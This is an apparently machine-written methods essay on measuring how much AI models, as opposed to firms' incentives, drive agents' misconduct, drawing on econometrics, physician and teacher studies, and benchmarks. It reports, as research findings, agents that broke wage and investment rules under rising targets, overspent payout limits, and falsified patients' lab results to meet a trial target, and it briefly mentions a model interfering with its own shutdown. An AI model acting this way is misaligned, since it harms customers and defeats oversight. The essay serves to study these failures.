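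Agencies across the government began to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures while the case went on, then ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). But the Pentagon had also relied on a different law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under that law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

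Agencies responded differently. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's head of technology said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but took longer because many of its systems contained it. It had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

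At the Pentagon, other conditions changed along with the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the background in the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and the designation followed.

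The Pentagon therefore replaced the model because it wanted different terms of use. In this design, terms of use belong to the firm effect, even though they are not targets or rewards. If the Pentagon's agents behaved differently after the switch, nobody could tell from the timing alone whether the new models or the new terms were the cause. The replacements may also differ from the versions that companies buy, since *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports early deployments of models adapted for the military.

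The order would make a better test at a civilian agency, such as one that uses AI to process benefit claims. The dispute over weapons and surveillance had nothing to do with benefits, so there is less reason to expect the agency's targets to have changed in the same week. But only some agencies stopped using Claude, and those that kept it may have been the ones with the best results. The analyst should therefore compare all the agencies that used Claude on February 26, whether or not they later stopped, with agencies that never used it.

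Suppose ten agencies used Claude on that date, and four of them stopped using it. If wrongly denied claims at the ten rose by 1 per 100 on average relative to the other agencies, the average effect at the four would be 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 per 100. Hua's division by 0.54 works the same way. The result would be wrong if the order also changed conduct in some other way, for example by making officials more cautious about automated decisions in general.

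Private contractors may offer another test. After the September ruling, lawyers advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that did so would also change the model that deals with its ordinary customers, for reasons unrelated to those customers.

### When firms switch at different times

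When model departures are spread over many months, a standard regression can give misleading results even if every date is random. For example, two retailers might replace Model A with Model B, one in the second quarter and the other in the third. B causes 1 extra wrong refusal per 100 in its first quarter and 4 per 100 in each later quarter, perhaps because engineers gradually give it more freedom.

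| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retailer | 5 | **6** | **9** |
| Late retailer | 5 | 5 | **6** |

The bold figures are those with Model B. In the second quarter, the early retailer's rate rose by 1, while the rate of the late retailer, which still used Model A, did not change. The estimate of 1 is correct.

In the third quarter, the late retailer's rate rose by 1, but the early retailer's rose by 3 because B's effect there was still growing. An analyst who uses the early retailer as the control would subtract 3 from 1 and conclude that B prevents 2 wrong refusals.

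A regression with firm effects, time effects and a single coefficient for using Model B makes both comparisons and averages them. It estimates the coefficient at −0.5, although B increased refusals at both retailers in every quarter they used it. Adding more retailers with the same pattern wouldn't correct the estimate.

The remedy is to compare firms that switch only with firms that haven't switched yet or never do. The analyst estimates the effect separately for each switching date and each month since the switch, then averages the results. Kharazian and colleagues followed the same rule when they compared earlier and later AI adopters. The method can't estimate an effect once every firm has switched. In the table, it recovers the first estimate of 1 but none of the effects in the third quarter.

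One of Hua's upgrade estimates may be biased by a recent release in the comparison group. For the move from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, the comparison group was developers using Opus 5.5, which had come out only six days earlier. If their merge rate was still adjusting, the comparison would subtract that adjustment from the effect of Sonnet 5.5. The suspension analysis is safer because all Fable 5 users lost the model at the same moment and the control group never had it.

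### Retired models

AI developers also retire old models on dates they announce in advance. A retirement forces every remaining user to switch, usually for reasons unrelated to any one retailer. Retirements happen regularly, whereas a government suspension may never happen again.

Advance notice lets firms choose when to switch. Suppose a developer announces in March that it will retire Model B in September. Retailers with active engineering teams may leave in April, and those still using B in August may be mostly those with nobody looking after the agent. An analyst who studied only the September switches would learn mostly about neglected agents. It is better to group retailers by the model they used on the day before the announcement and to start the event study on that day.

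After September nobody uses Model B, so the control group has to come from retailers on other models. If Model B was a low-cost model used mainly by small shops, those retailers may differ a lot from the ones that switched. Unlike the suspension, this switch has no return phase, so a trend that happened to begin in September would look exactly like an effect of the new model.

Switches that happen on different dates on different platforms would help. If a cloud provider kept Model B running for three months after the developer withdrew it, the provider's customers could serve as the control group for those months. Fable 5's return may have created a small gap between platforms, because Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

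Most users of a retired model probably move to its successor from the same developer, as they tend to do with ordinary upgrades. Researchers will therefore learn more from retirements about whether a developer's models are getting better or worse than about how they compare with a competitor's.

### How much of the gap closes

An effect of 3 extra refusals per 100 does not by itself show how much of the difference between two models' records comes from the models. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, found a simple way to express this share for doctors. Doctors in some American regions treat heart attacks far more aggressively than doctors in others. Molitor measured how often patients had a cardiac catheterization (a thin tube threaded into the heart's arteries) within two days of reaching the hospital. He followed 3,089 cardiologists who changed regions between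 1998 and 2012.

If a cardiologist moves from a region where 40% of patients have the procedure to one where 50% do, and the cardiologist's own rate then rises by 6.5 points, 0.65 of the 10-point gap has closed. A share of 0 would mean that cardiologists keep their old habits, and a share of 1 would mean that they adjust fully to the new region. Molitor excluded each cardiologist's own patients from the regional rates, because otherwise the cardiologist's habits would affect both sides of the comparison.

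Molitor's estimate was 0.63 when he compared cardiologists who had started in the same region, and 0.65 when he compared each cardiologist with their own earlier record. It was 0.80 when he measured the gap between hospitals instead of regions. The published version (Molitor 2018) gives the range as 0.6 to 0.8.

The cardiologists chose where to go, so Molitor checked whether aggressive ones had moved to aggressive regions. For each year from eight years before the move to seven years after it, he estimated how strongly cardiologists' behavior was related to the gap. He found no clear relationship before the move. In the first year after it, their behavior shifted by about two-thirds of the gap, and then hardly changed.

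Errors in measuring the gap would make the share that closed look too small. Molitor therefore also compared cardiologists who now worked at the same hospital and found that 0.17 of the gap between their old regions was still visible. The same errors would make this number too small as well, so at least 0.17 of the gap remained and at most 0.83 had closed.

For AI models, the retailer takes the cardiologist's place and the model takes the region's. Suppose Model A averages 4 wrong refusals per 100 at other retailers and Model B averages 8. A retailer replaces A with B, and its own rate rises from 6 to 9. The share is:

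$$s = \frac{\text{change at the retailer}}{\text{gap between the models' averages}} = \frac{9-6}{8-4} = 0.75$$

If the models' effects are the same at every firm and nothing else changed, B itself accounts for 3 of the 4 points between the averages, and the other point arises because the firms that use B are harsher. The share would be 1 if the whole gap came from the models, and 0 if replacing A with B changed nothing and B's record were worse only because of the firms that use it.

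The share can also fall outside this range. In the first example of three firms and three models, Model X averaged 12 wrong refusals and Model Z averaged 10, although Z adds 8 more than X at any given firm. A new firm that replaced X with Z would expect 2 fewer wrong refusals and get 8 more, a share of −4. An average over many switches could hide cases like this one.

In Hua's coding data from seven Wednesdays in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests that named Opus 4.8 than for those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference was only 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. By this rough estimate, the models accounted for at most about a third of the gap, and the rest reflected who used them and for what.

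The share of the gap closed may also change over time. Suppose a retailer that scores refunds avoided replaces Model B with the milder Model A, and its rate of wrong refusals falls at once from 12 to 9. Its engineers keep choosing whichever instructions avoid the most refunds, and after six months the rate is back up to 11.5. The share has dropped from 0.75 to about 0.13. The early figure measures the effect of changing the model while everything else stayed the same, and the later one includes the firm's response. A 19-day suspension could reveal only the early figure, so a regulator who relied on it might expect a change of model to protect customers for much longer than it would.

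## When a model responds differently to different incentives

The additive equation gives each model a single constant, so it cannot describe a model that behaves well at most firms but badly at firms with a refund target. To do that, an analyst has to add an interaction, the part of an outcome that depends on the pairing of model and firm.

In the example of North and South, the additive equation predicted that South with Model A would wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 valid claims. But suppose only South scores its agent on refunds avoided, and this scoring has no effect on Model A. When South tries Model A, it wrongly refuses 2 of every 100.

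| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (no target) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| South (refund target) | 2 | 11 | 9 |

With the interaction, the equation is:

$$y_{ft} = \mu_{m(f,t)} + \phi_f + \eta_{f,m(f,t)} + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

If we set $\eta$ to zero for the other three pairings in the table, then $\eta$ for South with Model A is 2 − 8 = −6, the result minus the prediction.

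Model B is now 3 worse than Model A at firms without a target and 9 worse at firms with one. If a share $s$ of the firms in a study have targets, the average difference is:

$$3(1-s) + 9s = 3 + 6s$$

A study in which 10% of firms have targets would report an average of 3.6, and one in which 90% do would report 8.4. Both averages are correct, but neither applies to any retailer in the example. The additive equation's estimate also depends mainly on firms that have used both models. If only firms without targets switch, the estimate stays at 3 even when most firms have targets. The firm effect is just as ambiguous, because South is 6 worse than North with Model B and no worse with Model A.

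An analyst can't estimate a separate $\eta$ for every pairing of model and retailer, because most retailers have used only two or three models, so most pairings have no data. With ten models and 1,000 retailers, there are 10,000 pairings. The additive equation describes them with 1,009 parameters, and a full set of interactions would add another 8,991.

Some interactions also depend on the units. Suppose a target raises one model's rate of misconduct from 1% to 2% and another's from 33% to 50%. The second model's rise is much larger in percentage points (17 against 1), but the odds (the chance of misconduct divided by the chance of none) roughly double for both. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer odds in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Customers have more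 reason to care about percentage points, because on 10,000 valid claims the target would cause 100 extra refusals with the first model and 1,700 with the second. The interaction between North and South would remain in any units, because the target affects Model B but not Model A.

### Eight models under three kinds of pressure

In a laboratory, researchers can test every model under every condition. Ling and colleagues did this for eight models with a benchmark called EconSafeBench. In its 828 cases, the agents manage investments, quote prices to traders, advise clients, set wages or run a sales platform. The table gives the percentage of the agents' actions that broke the rule under each source of pressure.

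| Model | Performance goal only | User's request | Pressure from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.8 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| o3-mini | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 |

Ling and colleagues do not divide this variation between models and pressure, but the 24 averages are enough to do so. Gemini-2.5-Flash averages 23.9%, and the overall average is 23.4%. The "performance goal only" column averages 17.6%, 5.8 points below the overall average. An additive model therefore predicts about 18.1% for Gemini with only a performance goal. The actual figure is 13.8%, so the interaction is −4.3 points. Repeating this for every cell and summing the squared deviations attributes about 73% of the variation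 to the model, 15% to the source of pressure and 12% to the interaction.

The model's three-quarters share depends heavily on which models are included. Most of it comes from GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, which broke few rules, and the small Qwen2.5-7B, which broke many. Without those three, the same calculation gives 6% to the model, 81% to the source of pressure and 13% to the interaction, so a firm's choice among the other five models hardly matters on average. The 15% share for the source of pressure does not measure how much incentives matter, because the table varies where the pressure comes from, not how strong it is, and has no column without pressure.

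Some models rank differently in particular settings than they do on average. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate overall but the highest of all eight models in cases about privacy, at 41.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke rules less often than GLM-5 when advising clients and assessing credit (6.2% against 11.7%) but far more often when running a sales platform (75.0% against 7.8%). A bank and an online marketplace could therefore correctly rank these two models in opposite orders.

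The sharpest reversal concerned limits on how much of a portfolio an agent could put into one investment. When given only a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of cases, and two more did so in over 30%. When the user explicitly asked for a trade above the limit, none of the eight models made one, so all of them would have passed a test that used only explicit requests.

### Raising the target

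Ling and colleagues also varied the strength of an incentive. They ran each agent for 30 periods, gave it a memory of earlier periods, and raised its target every ten periods. In matched control runs, the target stayed at its first level.

In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the minimum, but the other five models paid less in 47% to 100% of their decisions in the last ten periods. In the investment task, seven models went from no violations to breaking the limit in at least 90% of decisions as soon as the target exceeded what a permitted trade could achieve. These included GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had respected the minimum wage. Gemini-2.5-Flash's violation rate rose only to 20%, then to 45%. No model broke the rule in either task while the target was easy to meet.

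The control runs differed only in the target, so the higher target caused the violations. But whether a model broke the wage rule under the higher target depended on the model. An auditor who visited during the first ten periods would have found eight models with perfect records and might have concluded that the choice of model didn't matter.

The sudden jump also suggests that an analyst should record how far a target exceeds what the agent can achieve within the rules, as well as the target itself. A target of refusing 20% of refund claims may do little harm at a shop where 25% of claims are fraudulent, but at a shop where 5% are, the agent can meet it only by turning away honest customers.

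### Orders and hints

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it matters how a firm expresses its target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, puts twelve models in 40 scenarios where an agent must follow rules while working toward a performance measure. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. An agent using MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

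Each scenario has two versions with the same files and tools. The "mandated" version requires a particular result, such as statistical significance in an analysis. The "incentivized" version only mentions the benefits of a good result, such as a better chance of publication. A panel of AI judges decided whether each agent had deliberately broken the rules.

| Model | Violations, incentivized | Violations, mandated | Scenarios failed only when incentivized | Scenarios failed only when mandated |
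|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 4 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 1 | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 1 | 6 |

In this sample, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5 were almost equally safe when the result was only hinted at. When they were ordered to produce it, gpt-oss-120b behaved much worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit demand may trigger a model's training to refuse, while a hint does not. This explanation would also fit the position-limit cases.

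But the evidence for a reversal is thin. GPT-5.5 behaved differently in only five scenarios, which split 4 to 1. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 38% of the time. For gpt-oss-120b, which split 8 to 1, the figure is about 4%, but one such result among twelve models is not surprising. These two models are also the most extreme of the twelve.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in either version, but incentives could still affect it. Li and colleagues calculate that its record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% of scenarios. Stronger pressure could also make it fail, as happened with the models that had perfect records until their investment targets rose.

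### Teams of agents

Interactions also appear when several agents work together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated customer service department in which one customer contacts five agents in turn, asking each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent may pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy limits the total to $40 per quarter, so a team can break the policy even if every agent stays within its own limit. Paying more raises the agents' customer satisfaction scores, so the agents have an incentive to be too generous.

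Ma and colleagues ran each of ten models three times under mild pressure and three times under strong pressure. Strong pressure added warnings from a manager, a dashboard showing the consequences of poor performance, and more demanding instructions. The agents jointly exceeded the limit in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

The average understates how much pressure can matter. With five of the ten models, the agents jointly exceeded the limit in all six runs, so stronger pressure could not raise the rate. Subtracting those models from the published totals leaves 6 violations in 15 runs under mild pressure and 11 in 15 under strong pressure. A test that is too tempting hides models' sensitivity, as does one that is too easy. Three runs per condition are too few to show which of the remaining models were most sensitive.

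In a separate test, an agent reviewed a claim that blamed an outside vendor for a service failure the company had caused. Giving the person who made the claim power over the reviewer's staffing and evaluation raised the rate of wrong conclusions by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 25 for Grok 4.20 Reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra reached the right conclusion every time. This test was also small, with 16 runs per model. No model was the safest in all five kinds of failure in the study.

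A firm can also use controls to make a model's sensitivity to incentives matter less. After Ma and colleagues had an AI agent repair the controls on compensation, none of 20 new runs exceeded the $40 limit. They tested the repair with only one model, but a control that blocks payments over the limit should work whichever model attempts them. Two firms with the same model and the same target may therefore behave differently because one has better controls.

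### Is sensitivity to incentives a disposition?

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because fragility is a tendency to break when struck. On this view, a model's tendency to refuse valid claims when given a refund target is also a disposition, even if no firm has given the model such a target.

Järviniemi and colleagues take a similar approach. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features, such as whether the agent's goal conflicted with its users' wishes. They argue that researchers should study how conduct changes with these features, because a raw rate of misconduct has too many possible explanations. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may tend to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that would make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown and keeping everything else the same helps distinguish these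 explanations.

The wage experiment is strong evidence that models differ in how they respond to the same target. If AI simply did what it was told, as the Entrepreneur article put it, they would all respond in much the same way. This weakens the opposing view, which holds that responding to a target is just obedience and that the firm is responsible for what it asked.

A better objection is that a model's sensitivity to incentives may depend too much on the setting to be a property of the model. Li and colleagues compared two scenarios in which agents did nearly the same statistical work. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. These are only two scenarios, but if sensitivity can differ that much between them, a model may not have a single sensitivity that stays the same across firms.

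Data can therefore settle part of the disagreement. If Model B responds to refund targets at most firms about as strongly as it does at South, its sensitivity is a disposition. If its response varies unpredictably from firm to firm, the analyst can only describe particular pairings of model and firm.

Calling sensitivity a disposition would not settle who is to blame. Suppose the target is the only difference between South and North. Dropping the target would prevent 6 of South's 11 wrong refusals, and replacing Model B with Model A would prevent 9. These add up to 15, more than the 11 refusals, because some refusals occur only with both the model and the target, as the lies did in the experiment with the private note.

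### Giving each model its own slope

Estimating thousands of separate interactions is hopeless, but an analyst can estimate one slope per model, as Bertrand and Schoar did for managers' responses to cash and market value. The equation becomes:

$$y_{ft} = \mu_{m(f,t)} + \gamma_{m(f,t)} Z_{ft} + \phi_f + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

$Z_{ft}$ is the measured strength of the firm's refund target and is zero if the firm has no target. The intercept $\mu_m$ is the model's effect at a firm without a target, and the slope $\gamma_m$ is the number of wrong refusals the model adds per unit of $Z_{ft}$. With ten models, this specification has ten slopes instead of 8,991 interactions.

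If no firm changes its target, the data can show only the differences between the slopes. The table below gives two explanations of the rates at North and South, where $Z$ is 1 at South and 0 at North.

| | Target explains South | Target and records explain South |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of Model A | 0 | −4 |
| Slope of Model B | 6 | 2 |
| South's firm effect, relative to North | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted rate at South with Model A | 2 | 2 |
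| Predicted rate at South with Model B | 11 | 11 |

B's slope is 6 higher than A's in both columns, but South's high rate is due mainly to its target in the left column and to its muddled order records in the right. South could test which column is correct by dropping the target while keeping Model B. Its rate would fall from 11 to 5 if the left column is correct, but only to 9 if the right column is.

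A model's response to incentives may also not follow a straight line. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of choosing a supplier, with an environmental rule that made the legal choice nearly twice as expensive. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. With a small fine and a low chance of an audit, it obeyed only 34% of the time, and with a large fine and a likely audit, it always obeyed again. Fitting a straight line to these results could make it look as if penalties hardly affect Gemini. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, obeyed at least 90% of the time at every level.

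Okamoto and colleagues compare Gemini's result to an experiment at day-care centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. An analyst with enough data should estimate a separate effect for each level of an incentive.

Models can respond to an incentive in the opposite direction from people. In *GAIN* (2026), a personal incentive made people depart from a rule more often, in 20.1% of cases instead of 10.9%. Under the same pressure, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. In Wang's *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), nine models estimated account balances on behalf of a human auditor. When somebody who disputed the estimate also hinted at a promotion or job for the auditor, the models became less likely to give way, and most of them reported the matter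 to a more senior person. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), eight of nine models responded to outside consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious, but different models responded to different consequences.

A bonus for the retailer's staff and a score for its agent may therefore need separate slopes, even if both reward the same refusals. The slopes would help firms choose a remedy. Okamoto and colleagues instructed the models to follow the law whatever the user asked, then tested them against nine kinds of pressure from employees. At the two lowest levels of enforcement, the instruction raised compliance by an average of 76 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Adding this instruction might be enough for a retailer using Grok, but one using GLM would probably need a different model or an outside check.

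### Complicated work and larger differences

Incentives aren't the only feature of a firm that can change how much a model matters. Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a theory of when firms' circumstances magnify the differences between human managers. In their model, a manager has limited time to study two areas, such as marketing and operations. The share of the uncertainty about area $i$ that the manager removes is:

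$$q_i = 1 - e^{-\lambda(T_i + t_i)}$$

$T_i$ is the manager's existing expertise, $t_i$ is the attention the manager gives the area, and $\lambda$ is the speed of learning, which is low in a complex environment. Each extra unit of attention removes less uncertainty than the last. If good decisions were all that mattered, a marketing expert would therefore spend more time on operations, and differences between managers would shrink.

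But employees also have to understand the strategy and carry it out. When strategies are hard enough to explain, the manager does best to explain only one, in the area that seems to offer the larger opportunity. A marketing expert is more likely to notice large opportunities in marketing, so time spent studying operations will often be wasted. In a complex environment, the expert therefore studies marketing even more.

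For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5, a manager with expertise of 1 in marketing and 0.6 in operations has removed 39% of the uncertainty about marketing and 26% of the uncertainty about operations before devoting any attention to either. Devoting one unit of attention entirely to marketing raises the marketing figure to 63% and widens the gap from 13 points to 37. Devoting 0.3 to marketing and 0.7 to operations instead raises both figures to 48%.

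Dessein and Santos predict the first pattern in complex environments where attention is scarce, and the second in simpler ones. Small differences between managers could therefore produce very different firms in a new industry but almost identical ones in a mature industry. Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2022), in *Managing with Style?*, report supporting evidence from managers at two unrelated companies.

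This explanation may not apply to AI agents, since they may not divide their attention in this way. But one result from Wang's audit experiment resembles what it predicts. The nine models behaved alike where professional rules were explicit and differently where the rules left room for judgment. A simpler explanation is that an explicit rule leaves only one acceptable answer. If models do differ more in complicated work, the additive equation will understate their differences at firms with complicated claims and overstate them elsewhere. An analyst could check whether they do by comparing valid claims that require one document with valid claims that require five. The right answer is clear in both groups, so the auditor can still count wrong refusals.

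### From the laboratory to real firms

Laboratory experiments are the best evidence that models and incentives interact, because firms' preferences among models can't distort the results. They can also test pairings of models and incentives that may be too rare or too harmful to observe in business.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often misconduct happens. Li and colleagues say their benchmark can't estimate the rate of incidents in real deployments. One reason is that researchers often design tests to produce misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their tests and had to change them until some appeared.

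This can also distort estimates of sensitivity. Suppose a researcher repeatedly rewrites a scenario that includes a refund target until the agent refuses valid claims, and then removes the target. Refusals will probably fall even if the target had no special influence, because the researcher tuned the other details with the target in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their changes on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models.

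An agent at a real firm may also have to infer an incentive from deadlines, logs and old messages. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places most of its incentives in such documents. It also compares two permitted shortcuts, one that helps the agent and one that doesn't, which separates the effect of usefulness from the effect of permission.

Even a realistic experiment leaves out how firms react. If Model B refuses too many claims at firms with refund targets, some of those firms will notice and replace it. The firms still using B will be mostly those without targets, where it wrongly refuses only 5 in 100. An analyst who looked only at current users would find B fairly harmless, because the firms where it did the most damage had stopped using it.

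Experiments and data from real firms can be used to check each other. Suppose an experiment finds that B makes 3 more wrong refusals per 100 than A without a target and 9 more with one, and a survey finds that 30% of retailers have targets. If the experiment carries over to real firms, replacing A with B at a representative group of retailers should add 4.8 wrong refusals per 100. If the real increase is only 3, then either B is less sensitive to targets outside the laboratory or the retailers with targets have controls that the experiment left out.

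## Testing whether an estimated model effect predicts behavior in a new firm

If a model effect is real, it should predict what happens at the next firm that adopts the model. An analyst can test this by writing down the expected change before the firm switches and comparing it with the actual change. Education researchers have run similar tests on schoolteachers, and their work shows how such tests can mislead.

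### Teacher value-added

A teacher's value-added is the teacher's effect on students' test scores. Researchers estimate it from past classes with an equation like this:

$$A_{ijt} = \beta X_{ijt} + \mu_j + \theta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

$A_{ijt}$ is the score of student $i$, who has teacher $j$ in year $t$. $X_{ijt}$ contains facts about the student and the class, most importantly the student's scores from the year before. $\mu_j$ is the teacher's value-added. The last two terms are luck. $\theta_{jt}$ affects the whole class, like a dog barking outside during the test, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ affects one student. When we apply this to AI, the model replaces the teacher, a firm replaces the class, and a refund claim replaces the student.

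School districts have used these estimates to evaluate teachers, although principals don't assign classes at random. A teacher who always gets the most motivated students may look better than a colleague who teaches just as well.

### Shrinking the estimate

The teacher with the highest estimate is probably good but has probably also been lucky, and the luck won't carry over to the next class. Researchers therefore multiply each estimate, measured from the average teacher, by its reliability:

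$$\text{forecast}_j = r\,\hat\mu_j, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The signal variance is how widely the true effects vary, and the noise variance is how widely an estimate varies around its true effect. Correcting the estimates for noise is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the average.

In the refund example with North, South and East, the estimated effects of Models A, B and C were 0, 3 and 1, so B is 1.67 above the average of 1.33. If the signal variance is 2.25 and the noise variance is 1.5, the reliability is 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 1.5), or 0.6, and the forecast for B is 0.6 × 1.67, or 1.0 above average. If the other estimates are equally reliable, a retailer that replaces A with B should expect 1.8 more wrong refusals per 100 valid claims, rather than the 3 originally estimated.

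Auditing more claims at the same firm raises reliability only up to a point. Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, found a standard deviation of 0.219 for teachers' effects on math scores and 0.177 for luck that affected a whole class. By these figures, even with unlimited students in the class, one year's results would have a reliability of only about 0.6. Four years' results could reach 0.86. Similarly, auditing a million claims at one retailer can't remove what was peculiar to that retailer, so the analyst needs more firms.

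Shrinkage doesn't correct for selection. Kane and Staiger estimate the signal variance from how closely a teacher's results in one year match the next year's, assuming that luck doesn't repeat. But if a teacher gets the best students every year, the calculation includes that advantage in the teacher's effect.

### The forecast test

To detect this problem, the analyst regresses actual changes on predicted ones:

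$$\Delta y_f = a + \lambda\,\Delta\hat y_f + e_f$$

$\Delta\hat y_f$ is the forecast for firm $f$, and $\Delta y_f$ is what happened. A slope $\lambda$ of 1 means that for every extra wrong refusal in the forecast, one more occurs on average. Economists define forecast bias as $1-\lambda$, so if the slope is 0.7, the bias is 30%, and 30% of the predicted difference doesn't appear. The estimates must be shrunken for this test, because with unshrunken estimates, noise alone would pull the slope down to about 0.6 in the refund example.

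The test is also too easy to pass if firms keep choosing models in the usual way. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) predicted scores in ordinary classes from the same teachers' other years and found a slope of 0.998. They expected this, because their method produces a slope of about 1 as long as teachers keep getting the same kinds of students. Similarly, if every firm that adopts Model B introduces a refund target in the same month, an analyst can predict the next adopter's refusals very well and still be wrong to attribute them to B. A convincing test needs new pairings of firms and models that arise for some reason other than firms' usual way of choosing.

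### Swapping classes in Los Angeles

Kane and Staiger created such pairings by random assignment in 78 pairs of Los Angeles classrooms, with 3,194 students. For each pair, the principal drew up two class lists and agreed that swapping the teachers would be equally satisfactory. The school district then decided at random whether to swap the teachers. Kane and Staiger had already estimated each teacher's value-added from earlier years, in several ways, and they checked how well the difference between the two teachers' estimates predicted the difference between their new classes.

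| How they estimated value-added | Slope, math | Slope, English |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with no adjustment | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted for earlier scores and for the students' and classmates' characteristics | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Compared each student only with the same student in other years | 1.86 | 2.14 |

With no adjustment, about half of the predicted difference did not appear, presumably because some teachers had been getting stronger students. Ranking AI models by their average refusals is the same mistake. The third method instead understated the differences between teachers by about half.

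The second method did well, but 78 pairs are too few to rule out a large bias. The 95% interval for its math slope runs from about 0.5 to 1.2. About 15% of students changed teachers during the year, which would pull the slope slightly below 1 even without bias. Even if the best forecasts were unbiased, they captured only about 53% of the true variation among teachers.

The result also covers only classes that principals had agreed to swap between teachers. A principal who believed that only one teacher could handle a certain class would not have offered it. Similarly, retailers that let a researcher pick their AI model at random would probably be those that consider the models interchangeable, and they may not be the ones where the choice matters most.

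The effects also faded. A year later, when the students had other teachers, only about half of the original difference in math was left. An analyst should therefore say which months a forecast covers, especially if the retailer's engineers will keep adjusting the agent.

### Teachers who changed grades or schools

Chetty and colleagues wanted a more precise test than an experiment could give, so they used ordinary staff changes in New York City schools. Each year, about 30% of teachers moved to another grade in the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district, and 6% left the district.

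Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes and replaces one of their teachers with someone whose estimated value-added is 0.3 higher. The school's average fourth-grade score should rise by 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.1. Chetty and colleagues compared predicted changes like this one with the actual changes from one year's students to the next. Because they used the whole grade's average, it didn't matter which students the principal put in which class. They also left both years out when estimating value-added, so that a lucky year could not raise both the forecast and the result.

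The slope was 0.974, which implies a forecast bias of 2.6%, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the bias was 9.1%. Adjusting for earlier scores removed most of the bias, which exceeded 40% without that adjustment.

Old results predicted less well than recent ones. In elementary school math, the reliability of a single class's results fell from 0.43 when predicting one year ahead to 0.25 when predicting seven. The economists therefore gave recent classes more weight. An analyst of AI models may also need to give recent results more weight, because firms change how they use a model even if the model stays the same.

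### Did better students arrive with the better teachers?

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the test with data from North Carolina and got a slope of 1.030. Rothstein then ran it on the same students' scores from the year before, when most of them had not yet met the new teachers. The slope should have been zero but was 0.144. Schools that gained better teachers also seemed to gain better-prepared students, so the teachers got credit for some of the students' head start. When Rothstein used the students' progress during the year instead of their final scores, the slope fell to 0.889.

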